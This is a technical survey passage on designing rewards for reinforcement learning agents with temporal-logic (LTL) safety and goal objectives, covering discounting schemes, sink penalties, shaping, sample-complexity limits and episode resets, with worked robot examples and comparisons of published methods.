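Earlier methods took rewards more directly from the automaton. In 2014, Sadigh and co-authors used a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each made up of a set of "bad" transitions and a set of "good" ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. Their method picks one pair and gives a positive reward for its good transitions and a negative reward for its bad ones.

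*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples. One is a grid of four cells in which the agent has to settle in either of two good cells and never enter a bad one. From the start, the action "go" leads to one good cell with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p, and the action "rest" keeps the agent where it is. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each good cell belongs to a different Rabin pair, so whichever pair the designer picks, one of the good cells gives no reward. An agent that lands there leaves to look for the other and risks entering the bad cell on the way. The probability of satisfying the formula falls from 1 to 1/(2 − p) or 1/(1 + p), depending on the pair. With p = 0.5, both are two thirds.

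The other counterexample needs only a deterministic Büchi automaton, so switching to an LDBA does not avoid it. The task is to visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. Action a guarantees success, while action b leads to a green cell with probability p and otherwise to the blue cell. If all accepting transitions give the same reward and p is above one half, the policy with the highest average reward chooses b.

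Voloshin and colleagues calculate the returns for a choice of this kind. Action A leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a sink. With a reward of 1 per visit and an ordinary discount γ, the expected return is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B. B has the higher return whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ), which is just over one half for γ = 0.99. The agent will then accept an almost even chance of failure in order to be rewarded twice as often, although the formula requires only that the visits never stop.

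The formula G safe ∧ F goal does not have this problem, because every run that reaches the goal safely receives reward at the same rate. It still has the other two: discounting delayed reward favours the short route, and a late violation lowers the return too little.

### Removing the discount on delay

Hahn and colleagues repair the reward by adding a target state t to the product. At each accepting transition, the run jumps to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent maximises its probability of reaching t. A run with n accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζ^n, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. The scheme with two discount factors would give the same value for γ_B = ζ and γ = 1.

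Hahn and colleagues prove that a policy's probability of reaching t is at least its satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters the part of the product where it stays forever. A policy that maximizes the probability of reaching t therefore also maximizes the satisfaction probability if (1 − ζ)f_max is smaller than δ. Here f_max is the largest f of any policy, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the optimal policies and the best suboptimal policy. For the two charging stations, f_max is 100 and δ is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.994 is high enough.

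If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. In practice, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, must distinguish values that may be very close. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component without any, while the other has none until it reaches a component where acceptance is certain. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps with a low ζ, the algorithm rated both chains equally and chose between them at random, which gives a satisfaction probability of 0.5. With a higher ζ, the probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the bad chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. A model checker with access to the transition probabilities confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the algorithm had computed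 on the full set of 21 models, which includes both counterexamples.

Without a discount on delay, the robot with two routes may never leave. Waiting one step at the start and then taking the long route has the same estimated value as taking it at once, so a robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever. The tool by Hahn and colleagues avoids this by choosing at random among all actions with the maximum value, so the robot eventually leaves. With γ slightly below 1, waiting has a slightly lower value than leaving, so there is no tie.

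Voloshin and colleagues arrive at the same value function under the name of eventual discounting. An accepting state pays 1 and multiplies later rewards by γ, and all other states leave them undiscounted. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the return of a run with n accepting visits is 1 − γ^n. What they add is an explicit bound on the error. If O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing runs, the satisfaction probability of the learned optimum is at most

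2 log(1/γ) · O

below the best achievable one. For the two charging stations, O is 100. The bound is 2.01 for γ = 0.99, which tells us nothing about a probability, but 0.20 for γ = 0.999 and 0.02 for γ = 0.9999.

O is finite if the environment has finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many policies, O can be infinite, for example if some policies patrol correctly for an arbitrarily long time before they fail. Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". This is a fair point about practical relevance, but an infinite O still makes the bound uninformative.

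Their experiments test a separate technique, counterfactual replay, and do not compare eventual discounting with ordinary discounting. Counterfactual replay relies on the automaton being known. After each step in the environment, the program computes the transition that would have occurred from every automaton state and stores them all as experience. An agent can then practise the second half of a task before it has completed the first. Agents with this technique learned clearly faster than agents without it in grid worlds, a continuous two-dimensional world and a game of Pacman, but the difference was small in a simple driving simulator.

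### Choosing the parameters in practice

All these guarantees hold for a discount "close enough" to 1, but a designer has to choose a specific value. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing it and a more flexible reward. The method adds to the product a counter of how many accepting states the run has visited, up to a maximum K. An accepting state gives a reward r, which can depend on the counter, and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r. In the paper's experiments, r grows with the counter, so a path that passes a few accepting states and then fails receives little reward. With K = 0, the method is the same as the 2019 scheme with γ_B = 1 − U, where U is an upper limit on the reward.

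Their rule uses three quantities: the expected number C of accepting visits before a run gets stuck in a rejecting component, the expected number D of non-accepting states before it settles in an accepting one, and the expected number N of steps between accepting visits after that. They set

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D).

If C, D and N are unknown, C and D are replaced with |S|/p_min and N with |S|, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability.

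The rule leaves out the gap δ between the best policies, which matters in the example of the two charging stations. With C = 100, the rule gives U = 0.01 and hence γ_B = 0.99, the value at which the ramp has the higher return. The threshold by Hahn and colleagues includes the gap and requires a value above 0.994. The rule is a sensible starting point, but the designer should also try values closer to 1.

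Shao and Kwiatkowska evaluated learned policies with a model checker, which computes the exact satisfaction probability, instead of inferring success from the return. They ran each experiment 100 times. In their main test, a gridworld, an easy path leads past several accepting states into a dead end, while a random gate opens the way to lasting success. The version with the counter learned faster and more reliably than the 2019 scheme and the method by Hahn and colleagues, while an earlier method by Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge to the optimal policy. On a slippery frozen lake, where the agent must keep returning to a camp without falling into a hole, their versions with counterfactual updates converged after about 150,000 steps. The three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps.

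They also varied the parameters in the gate environment. Learning failed with U = 0.5, which corresponds to a γ_B of 0.5, and with γ = 0.9. It still succeeded with U = 0.01 and with γ = 0.995, which are closer to the limit than the defaults of 0.1 and 0.99. In general, though, a discount very close to 1 slows learning because value estimates take longer to settle.

### Averages instead of discounts

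Discounting gives later steps less weight, whereas "always" gives all steps equal weight. This suggests replacing the discounted return with the limit average, the long-run mean reward per step. For G safe ∧ F goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in "goal seen" and 0 for every other step. A run that reaches the goal and stays safe has an average of 1, regardless of how long it took to get there. Every other run has an average of 0, including one that becomes unsafe after a million steps in "goal seen". The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction probability, with no parameter to tune.

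For formulas that require repeated visits, the same reward raises the problem of frequency again. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) solves it for all LTL formulas. It calls a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. A reward that depends only on the current transition in the environment cannot achieve this. If a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, a car that does so and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as one that never leaves, because a single visit does not affect an average over infinitely many steps.

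The solution is a reward machine, an automaton whose rewards can depend on past events. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, they can pick out parts of the product in which the run can cycle through accepting states forever, and fix one action for each state in them. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent keeps to these actions, and no further reward once it deviates. Every run that keeps to them has the same average reward, regardless of how often it visits accepting states. If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine must also record all transitions seen so far and revise the choice of cycles as new ones appear, which makes it exponentially large.

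The paper adds a learning algorithm but reports no experiments. In round k, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within an error of 1/k, and fails with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities add up to at most about 1.6 over infinitely many rounds, so only finitely many rounds fail. The paper proves that from some round on, every successful round returns an optimal policy, but nobody can tell from the data when that round has been reached.

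Standard average-reward algorithms do not fill this gap, because their convergence proofs usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or something close to it. The unsafe sink violates this assumption, since no transition leads from "violated" back to "waiting". *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) addresses continuing tasks, which have no natural end. It represents the objective with a "good-for-MDP" Büchi automaton, a nondeterministic automaton that can be used to compute optimal strategies in an MDP. A task with a G safe clause is poorly suited to a single uninterrupted run, because after the first violation all rewards are 0 whatever the robot does, and it can learn nothing more about the task unless someone resets the automaton.

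### Why no fixed discount is enough

Alur and co-authors proved in 2021 that no translation from LTL to discounted rewards preserves optimality in every environment. The 2024 paper on limit averages starts from this result. The robot with two routes illustrates the obstacle. Let r be the risk of the short route, which was 0.1 so far. With γ = 0.99, the short route has the higher return whenever r is below 0.086, even though the long route has no risk. With γ = 0.999, this threshold drops to 0.009. Raising γ shrinks the range of risks for which the short route has the higher return, but no γ below 1 eliminates it.

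This happens because a discounted return changes gradually with the transition probabilities, while the satisfaction probability can jump. A robot that stays at the goal satisfies G safe with probability 1 if it faces no risk there, but with probability 0 if it faces any constant risk per step, however small. For a risk of 0.00001 per step and γ_B = 0.99, the return at the goal is 0.999, almost the same as for a risk-free robot.

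### What a finite number of trials can't show

A further limit concerns data, and changing the reward does not remove it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask whether an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience. They use the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion. For any error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities.

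They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but G safe, F goal and their conjunction are not.

The proof uses pairs of environments that an agent can't tell apart in time. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One of them leads to the goal with probability p at each attempt, the other leads to a pit with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is which. An agent that has not yet seen either outcome has to guess, and a wrong guess reduces the satisfaction probability of G safe ∧ F goal from 1 to 0. To guess right with a probability of at least 1 − δ in both environments, the agent needs at least

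log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples for p = 0.01, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 161,000 for p = 0.00001. As p approaches 0 the number grows without limit, and the agent doesn't know p. A better exploration strategy does not help, because the theorem also covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state at will.

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms, including the 2019 scheme and the method by Hahn and colleagues, behave accordingly. They varied p between 0.1 and 0.001 and the number of samples between 10 and 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but a smaller p required many more samples, so someone who doesn't know p can't tell how likely a given number of samples is to be enough.

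The same limit appears for the safety rule with a single action. Suppose the robot has stayed parked at the top of the stairs for N steps without an accident, with an unknown chance p of rolling off at each step. If p were larger than about 3/N, the chance of seeing no accidents would have been less than 5%, so we can be fairly confident that p is below 3/N. After 1,000 steps without an accident, the bound is 0.003.

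This is useful for a finite task. The risk over the next 100 steps is at most 100 times p, so 30,000 clean steps bound it at about 1%. But "always" covers infinitely many steps, and the chance of staying safe for n steps, (1 − p)^n, goes to 0 as n grows for every p above 0. If p is 0.0001, the robot has a 90% chance of a clean record over 1,000 steps, but it is certain to fall eventually if it stays there forever. A clean record of any finite length is therefore compatible with a satisfaction probability of either 1 or 0.

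### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The impossibility result applies to algorithms that must work in every environment. Yang and colleagues list several ways to avoid it, including supplying information about the environment that the agent can't get from its own trials.

The most direct information of this kind is a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. If the designer knows that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.01 per step, then p is either 0 or at least 0.01. A robot with a 0.01 risk of falling at each step would have less than a 5% chance of completing 299 steps without a fall, so 299 clean steps are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that parking is safe forever. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and co-authors that gives a PAC guarantee for LTL, given this limit. Another algorithm from the same year, by Fu and Topcu,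 requires knowledge of how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

A list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities, is also enough to answer the question about parking, since it shows whether a fall can happen at all. But if every action carries some risk, the agent must still estimate which action is least risky to find the best policy, and this takes many samples when the events are rare.

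The other workarounds need no such information, because the designer asks for less. The designer can replace "always" with a fixed horizon, which makes the formula finitary, so PAC algorithms exist for it. An algorithm can also return the best error bound it can prove within a time budget, but in the worst case that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Or the designer can fix the discount factors and accept the discounted return as the objective. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such relaxed objectives are PAC-learnable, as ordinary discounted rewards are. The guarantee would then cover the return and not the satisfaction probability, so it could apply to a policy like the one that parks on the ramp.

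The reliability of a guarantee based on outside knowledge depends on the source of that knowledge. A simulator's programmer can look up the smallest transition probability in the code. For a physical robot near stairs, a lower bound on the probability of any possible accident is an assumption about events that nobody has yet observed.

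## Penalising entry into the unsafe sink

Under the reward schemes described so far, a robot that falls loses only its future rewards. A sink penalty also gives the agent a reward of −c when the automaton enters the unsafe sink component. The penalty lets the agent learn from failed runs and offsets the preference for quick, risky routes that discounting creates. It also changes what the agent maximises, so a badly chosen c can do harm.

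### Learning from failed runs

Suppose the robot with two routes uses Q-learning. It starts with all value estimates at 0 and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. If its first attempt at the short route ends in the pit and there is no penalty, the robot learns nothing from the fall, because the estimate for that route stays at 0, the same as for waiting or for the long route. With a penalty of c = 1 and γ = 0.95, the estimate drops to −0.095, and the robot now prefers the options it has not tried.

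In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) say they use a penalty so that the policy improves from unsuccessful trials as well as successful ones.

The signal arrives only after a fall, so it cannot keep the robot safe while it learns. Learning is also slow when accidents are rare, because a risky route looks safe until the first fall, however large c is. The robot can also overestimate the risk. If the long route is closed and the robot falls on its first attempt at the short one, it will estimate a higher value for waiting and try the short route again only when it explores.

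### How c changes the choice of route

With γ = 0.95, the short route has an expected return of 0.855 − 0.095c, because the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and incurs the penalty c with probability 0.1, in both cases after one step. The long route has a return of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. Without a penalty, the robot learns to take the short route. A penalty of 1 lowers the short route's return to 0.760, still above 0.599. The long route has the higher return only if c exceeds about 2.7.

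If the long route is closed, the robot can only take the short route or wait, and waiting returns 0. The short route also returns 0 at c = 9, so for larger c the optimal policy is to wait forever. That policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, although the robot could satisfy the formula with probability 0.9 by taking the short route.

| γ | Long route beats short route if c exceeds | Long route closed: waiting beats short route if c exceeds |
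|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.1 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 0.99 | no penalty needed | 9 |

More generally, the robot accepts a risk of up to (1 − γᵏ)/(1 + c) to save k steps, and up to 1/(1 + c) to reach the goal at all. These formulas assume that a fall and an arrival by the risky route happen at the same step. With γ = 0.95 and no penalty, the robot accepts a 37% risk to save nine steps, which is far too high for a robot near stairs. Setting the penalty c to 2.7 reduces this to 10%, but the robot then refuses any route with a risk above 27%, even if it is the only way to the goal.

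To choose c, a designer therefore needs to know the risk of the shortcut, the number of steps it saves, the discount factor, the distance to the goal, and whether a safer route exists. For example, if the robot has to cross the dangerous spot first and then travel another twenty steps, the upper limit on c drops from 9 to about 3.2, because discounting shrinks the reward for success much more than the penalty.

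A single value of c may not suit every situation the robot encounters. Suppose the robot works in two buildings with γ = 0.95. In one, the short cut has a 1% risk and the ten-step route is safe, so c must exceed 36. In the other, the only route has a 10% risk, so c must stay below 9. No penalty maximises the probability of satisfaction in both buildings. With γ = 0.99, the lower limit falls to about 7.6, and any c between 7.6 and 9 works in both. With γ = 0.999, the robot makes the right choice in both without a penalty. A discount closer to 1 is therefore the better way to maximise satisfaction, although it slows learning.

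The penalty does not correct the other error of discounting, which is that late violations count for too little. In the example of the two charging stations, a robot that chooses the ramp is certain to roll off after 100 steps, while one that chooses the level station reaches it with probability 0.6. With γ_B = 0.99, discounting reduces the penalty for rolling off to 37% of its size. The ramp's return is γ(0.634 − 0.366c) and the level station's is γ(0.6 − 0.4c), so the ramp has the higher return for every penalty c, and a larger penalty increases the difference.

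### When the best policy stays the same

The penalty is harmless if the best policy without it never enters the unsafe sink. That policy remains the best under any penalty, because the penalty leaves its return unchanged and cannot raise the return of any other policy. This condition holds whenever some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the discount factors are close enough to 1 for such a policy to have the highest return.

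Without such a policy, the result depends on how runs can fail. With both discount factors close to 1, the return of a policy on a finite product is approximately

satisfaction probability − c × violation probability.

If every run either satisfies the formula or violates the safety rule, the two probabilities add up to 1, and the return equals (1 + c) times the satisfaction probability, minus c. Policies then have the same ranking for every c. The ranking can change only if some runs stay safe forever without reaching the goal, as when the robot waits at the start.

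Cai and Vasile's method gives the agent a negative reward whenever a safeguard corrects its action, and at the same time moves the automaton to an unsafe state. They make the broader claim (Theorem 3) that the optimal policy under this scheme still maximises the satisfaction probability in the limit. Their proof reduces the theorem to the claim that negative rewards in the unsafe sink do not change the optimal policy.

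According to Lemma 3, a preparatory result, the optimal policy always obeys the safety rule because it is "guaranteed to satisfy" the whole formula. But the paper assumes only that at least one policy satisfies the formula with non-zero probability. The robot whose long route is closed meets this assumption. Without a penalty, its optimal policy is to take the short route, which satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and breaks the safety rule with probability 0.1, so the lemma fails. With a sink penalty above 9, the best policy is to wait forever, so the claim about negative rewards in the sink fails too. The paper also assumes that the goal and the safety rule do not conflict, but does not define conflict. If this meant that some policy is certain to satisfy both, the assumption would supply the missing guarantee.

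The proof in the paper's appendix does not avoid the problem. It starts with an optimal policy that enters the unsafe sink with non-zero probability, and the first inference is that this policy visits accepting states only temporarily. But on the short route, nine runs in ten stay in an accepting state forever. The next step starts from a state where the policy is stuck after a violation, and compares its return from there with the supposedly positive return of a policy that satisfies the formula. However, no policy can satisfy the formula from inside the sink. A valid comparison would have to begin at the start state, where the outcome depends on the size of the penalty.

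The lemma holds in the first setting that Cai and Vasile describe, where a robot's motion contains an unknown but deterministic disturbance. From a given start, a deterministic policy then produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or does not. A non-zero satisfaction probability must therefore be 1, and the penalty is harmless for discount factors close enough to 1. They add that the disturbance could also include Gaussian noise, in which case an optimal policy may still risk violating the formula, and the argument no longer works.

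### Shaping rewards without changing the optimum

Potential-based shaping is a way of adding rewards that provably does not change which policies are optimal. The designer assigns a number Φ(x), called the potential, to every product state x. A step from x to x′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

In the discounted sum of these extra rewards along a run, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once. Only −Φ of the start state remains, which is the same for every policy. This holds only if the run continues indefinitely and Φ is a fixed, bounded function of the state.

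One could try to build a sink penalty with potential-based shaping, by setting the potential Φ to −10 in the unsafe sink and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.95, a robot that falls receives −9.5 at once. At every later step in the sink it receives 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5, and the discounted sum of these later rewards is exactly 9.5. The robot gets an immediate signal that the fall was bad, but the later rewards cancel the penalty, so the short route keeps its return of 0.855. A sink penalty can offset the bias of discounting only because no later rewards cancel it. If the program ends the episode at the fall and treats everything afterwards as worth 0, the robot never receives the later rewards, and the shaping term becomes an ordinary penalty of 9.5.

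Cai and Vasile use shaping to reward progress through the automaton. They give each state that the automaton has not yet visited a potential of η(1 − r_F), where η is a scaling parameter and r_F is their symbol for γ_B. With their settings of η = 1,000 and r_F = 0.9, this potential is 100. In their example of a robot that visits ten regions in order, they state that each step to a new automaton state earns the full 100. With a fixed potential of 100 in all these states and γ = 0.99, the steps would earn 99, −1, −1 and so on. The results differ because a state's potential drops to 0 once the automaton has visited it, and the drop is not subtracted from the agent's reward. The bonuses therefore add up instead of cancelling, and the theorem on potential-based shaping does not cover them. If they raise the reward for reaching the goal from at most 1 to about 100, a sink penalty has to be about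 a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

### Penalties that are provably large enough

A designer may want the robot to avoid every avoidable violation, even if that means never reaching the goal. The penalty then has a lower limit but no upper limit, and two papers calculate the lower limit for deterministic environments.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes unsafe states absorbing and gives a reward of −C at every step spent there. This is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on entry, or 2.7 when C = 0.135 and γ = 0.95. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025), once a run violates a safety formula, the program outputs a fixed reward, typically 0 or a negative number, at every remaining step. The runs are finite, so the total depends on when the violation occurs.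 If a run lasts 100 steps and the fixed reward is −1, a violation at step 10 gives a total penalty of 91 before discounting, and one at step 90 gives 11.

The calculation by Thomas and colleagues has to account for doomed states, such as that of a car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. The key assumption is that a violation follows within H steps of entering one, whatever the agent does. An agent that takes a fatal action can then collect at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps before it receives −C forever, so its return is at most

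(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe receives at least the minimum reward r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore has the higher value in every state if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) proves a similar result for a single penalty on failure. It compares the penalised problem with the constrained problem of maximising the return among all controllers that never fail when failure is avoidable. If there is an upper bound on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring, every penalty above some finite threshold gives solutions that are both safe and optimal for the constrained problem.

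The next table gives their threshold for rewards between 0 and 1 when the safe states guarantee a return of at most 0. The formula by Thomas and colleagues gives slightly lower values when converted to a single penalty.

| Longest time from a doomed state to failure | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 16 | 13 |
| 50 steps | 255 | 68 |
| 100 steps | 3,537 | 177 |

The threshold grows exponentially with the delay between the agent's fatal mistake and the resulting penalty. Massiani and colleagues point out that short-sighted agents can therefore need extremely large penalties. In practice, a very large penalty can also lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice.

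These theorems are consistent with the upper limit of 9 in the closed-route example. They apply to a designer who puts safety before everything else, as in the ranking by Bozkurt and colleagues, whereas the limit applies to one who wants to maximise the satisfaction probability.

The restriction to deterministic environments also matters, because in a stochastic environment a bound on the time to failure is not enough to choose c. The designer also needs a lower bound on the risks the robot might face. Suppose the short route has a risk r of a fall and the only alternative is to wait. To make the robot wait, c has to exceed (1 − r)/r, which is 9 for a risk of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, although the fall happens after a single step in all three cases.

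A fixed penalty is also poorly suited to keeping a risk below a chosen limit. Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that has a safe action with no reward and a rewarded action that leads to failure. The best policy within their risk limit takes the dangerous action with probability 0.1. However, the agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions have the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one. Methods for constrained MDPs treat the penalty as a Lagrange multiplier and adjust it during learning, but even with the correct multiplier, some optimal policies of the penalised problem can exceed the limit.

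The theory also assumes that the agent finds the true optimum, which requires knowledge of how the environment behaves. Thomas and colleagues therefore train a group of neural networks to predict the next state, and train the policy on short runs simulated with them. In their theoretical version, the agent values each action by its worst predicted outcome. If the predictions always include the true next state, the agent chooses a safe action in every state where at least one action has a high enough worst-case value. The version they tested averages over the predictions instead, because using the worst case was too conservative and probably hampered exploration. It computes C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and uses a ten-step horizon with γ = 0.99.

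They tested it on four simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward and must not fall over or, in one case, touch the ground with their head. For three of the robots, they first removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step without a fall, because it already encodes the safety goal. Losing a bonus of b per step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of b/(1 − γ). They report returns comparable to those of several other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. The method does not prevent violations during training, because its early predictions are too inaccurate.

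Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. The penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

### One penalty for many formulas

Some agents learn to follow many LTL formulas, including ones not seen in training, so the designer has to choose a penalty without knowing the task. DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate (2025), translates each new formula into an LDBA and lists sequences of labels to reach and avoid that would lead to acceptance. A trained network then picks the most promising sequence for the policy to follow. SemLTL, by Abate and colleagues, avoids this search, which becomes very slow for large automata. Its translation attaches one or two formulas to each automaton state, describing what the agent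 still has to do, and the policy receives a numerical summary of these formulas. SemLTL constructs automaton states only when a run reaches them.

SemLTL gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and −1 for reaching a sink. It uses an ordinary fixed discount. Abate and colleagues found, as the DeepLTL work had, that this provides a better training signal in practice than methods such as eventual discounting, although they acknowledge that those methods yield theoretically optimal policies.

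The experiments use γ = 0.94 in LetterWorld, a grid of letters, and γ = 0.998 in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot moves among coloured zones. For tasks that end at the goal, the formula for acceptable risks gives a rough idea of the effect of a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.94, an agent that maximises its return accepts a 21% risk to save nine steps, compared with 43% without a penalty. With γ = 0.998, the figures are 0.9% and 1.8%. The discount therefore affects caution far more than the penalty does in these settings.

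In tasks that continue indefinitely, the agent can collect many rewards of 1. With γ = 0.998, staying in an accepting state yields a discounted return of up to 500, so an agent that enters the sink from there loses far more in future rewards than it does through the penalty. Abate and colleagues normalise the rewards because returns differ so much in scale between the two kinds of task.

The table compares SemLTL with DeepLTL and with LTL2Action, an earlier system that gives the policy the remaining formula itself. It shows success rates on two groups of finite tasks, averaged over five training runs with 500 test episodes each. In the "avoid throughout" tasks, the agent has to visit several places in order without touching a forbidden one.

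| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small tasks | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, avoid throughout | 0.12 | no action within 600 seconds | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, small tasks | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ZoneEnv, avoid throughout | 0.39 | no action within 600 seconds | 0.79 |

SemLTL clearly handles larger formulas than its competitors. But the systems differ mainly in how they represent the task, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributes. The success rate of 0.79 also does not measure how often the robot entered a forbidden zone, because the other 21% of episodes include timeouts as well.

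For infinite tasks, Abate and colleagues report the average number of visits to accepting states. In tasks that require the robot to reach several zones and then stay in one forever, SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits in episodes of 5,000 steps, and DeepLTL averaged 914. This measure has the same weakness as the reward. A robot that stays in the right zone for 2,000 steps and then leaves still scores 2,000, even though its run has failed.

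SemLTL penalises every sink equally, so an agent receives the same penalty for entering a forbidden zone as for a harmless wrong guess. This is reasonable for a system designed only to satisfy formulas. A designer who considers unsafe failures worse than others can track the safety rule with a separate automaton and attach a larger penalty to its sink.

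## Ending and resetting episodes at a violation

Besides choosing a penalty, the designer has to decide what happens after a violation. Many programs end the episode and start a new one, since the run can no longer satisfy the formula.

### From the sink back to the start

Suppose the robot takes the short route and falls into the pit. A typical program then goes through these steps:

1. The automaton reads the pit's label, { }, and moves from "waiting" to "violated".
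2. The program stores the transition from (start, waiting) to (pit, violated) with its reward or penalty. It marks the transition as terminal, meaning that no later reward counts.
3. The learning algorithm updates its estimate for the short route.
4. The environment returns to its initial state and the automaton to "waiting".
5. The automaton reads the label of the start state, and a new episode begins.

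Step 4 has to reset both the environment and the automaton. If it reset only the environment, the automaton would stay in "violated" and the robot could never earn another reward. Resetting only the automaton would leave the robot in the pit, and the pit's label would send the automaton straight back to "violated".

The *LCRL* tool has a separate reset function for each part, and the automaton's reset function also restores the list of accepting sets. During an episode, the tool removes a set from this list once the run has visited it. Until the run has visited every set, the tool gives reward only for those still on the list. If the list were not restored, a new episode could begin with some sets already removed.

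In Hasanbeig and colleagues' example automaton, the transition function has no branch for the sink, state −1, so it returns −1 for every later label until the program calls the reset function. The paper does not specify whether the episode ends at −1 or continues to the step limit. The 2019 algorithm by Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues ends the episode when it reaches the sink.

By default, *LCRL* trains for 2,500 episodes of up to 4,000 steps. A robot that takes the short route every time will fall into the pit in about 250 of them. Ending each episode at the fall avoids almost a million steps that the robot would otherwise spend in the pit, but it doesn't prevent any of these falls, because the reset comes after the violation.

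Resets can increase the number of falls in a fixed number of steps. An untrained robot that falls after 20 steps on average will fall about 5,000 times in 100,000 steps if each fall starts a new episode. If it stayed in the pit until the episode's 4,000-step limit, it would fall only 25 times, but it would learn very little.

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A robot that has fallen can't do this in one uninterrupted run. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore introduce resets in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* to handle environments where some states cannot be reached from others.

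### Future rewards after a violation and after a time-out

After a step from x to x′ with reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the target

r + γ max Q(x′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in x′. The second term stands for all future rewards. At a violation there are none, so the target is r alone. At a time-out the robot could have carried on, and only the program stopped. The target must then keep the second term, although the episode is over.

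The next table shows what happens to the robot with two routes if the program mishandles falls. It assumes γ = 0.99, no penalty, and a value of 1 for reaching the goal and staying there. The long route has a value of 0.904.

| What the program does after a fall | Estimated value of the short route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counts no future reward | 0.891 | long |
| Adds an untrained estimate of 1 for the pit | 0.990 | short |
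| Adds the value of the start state after the reset | 0.989 | short |
| Deletes the failed run | 0.990 | short |

The error in the second row can persist because the program never stores a transition that begins in the pit, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the values are stored in a table and all start at 0, the error happens to do no harm. A neural network is riskier because it may give the pit a value similar to those of nearby cells, including cells next to the goal.

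In the third row, the program resets the environment before it stores the transition, so it records the start state as x′. The estimates are then the same as if a fall only moved the robot back to the start and used up one step. In the last row, the robot learns only from its successes.

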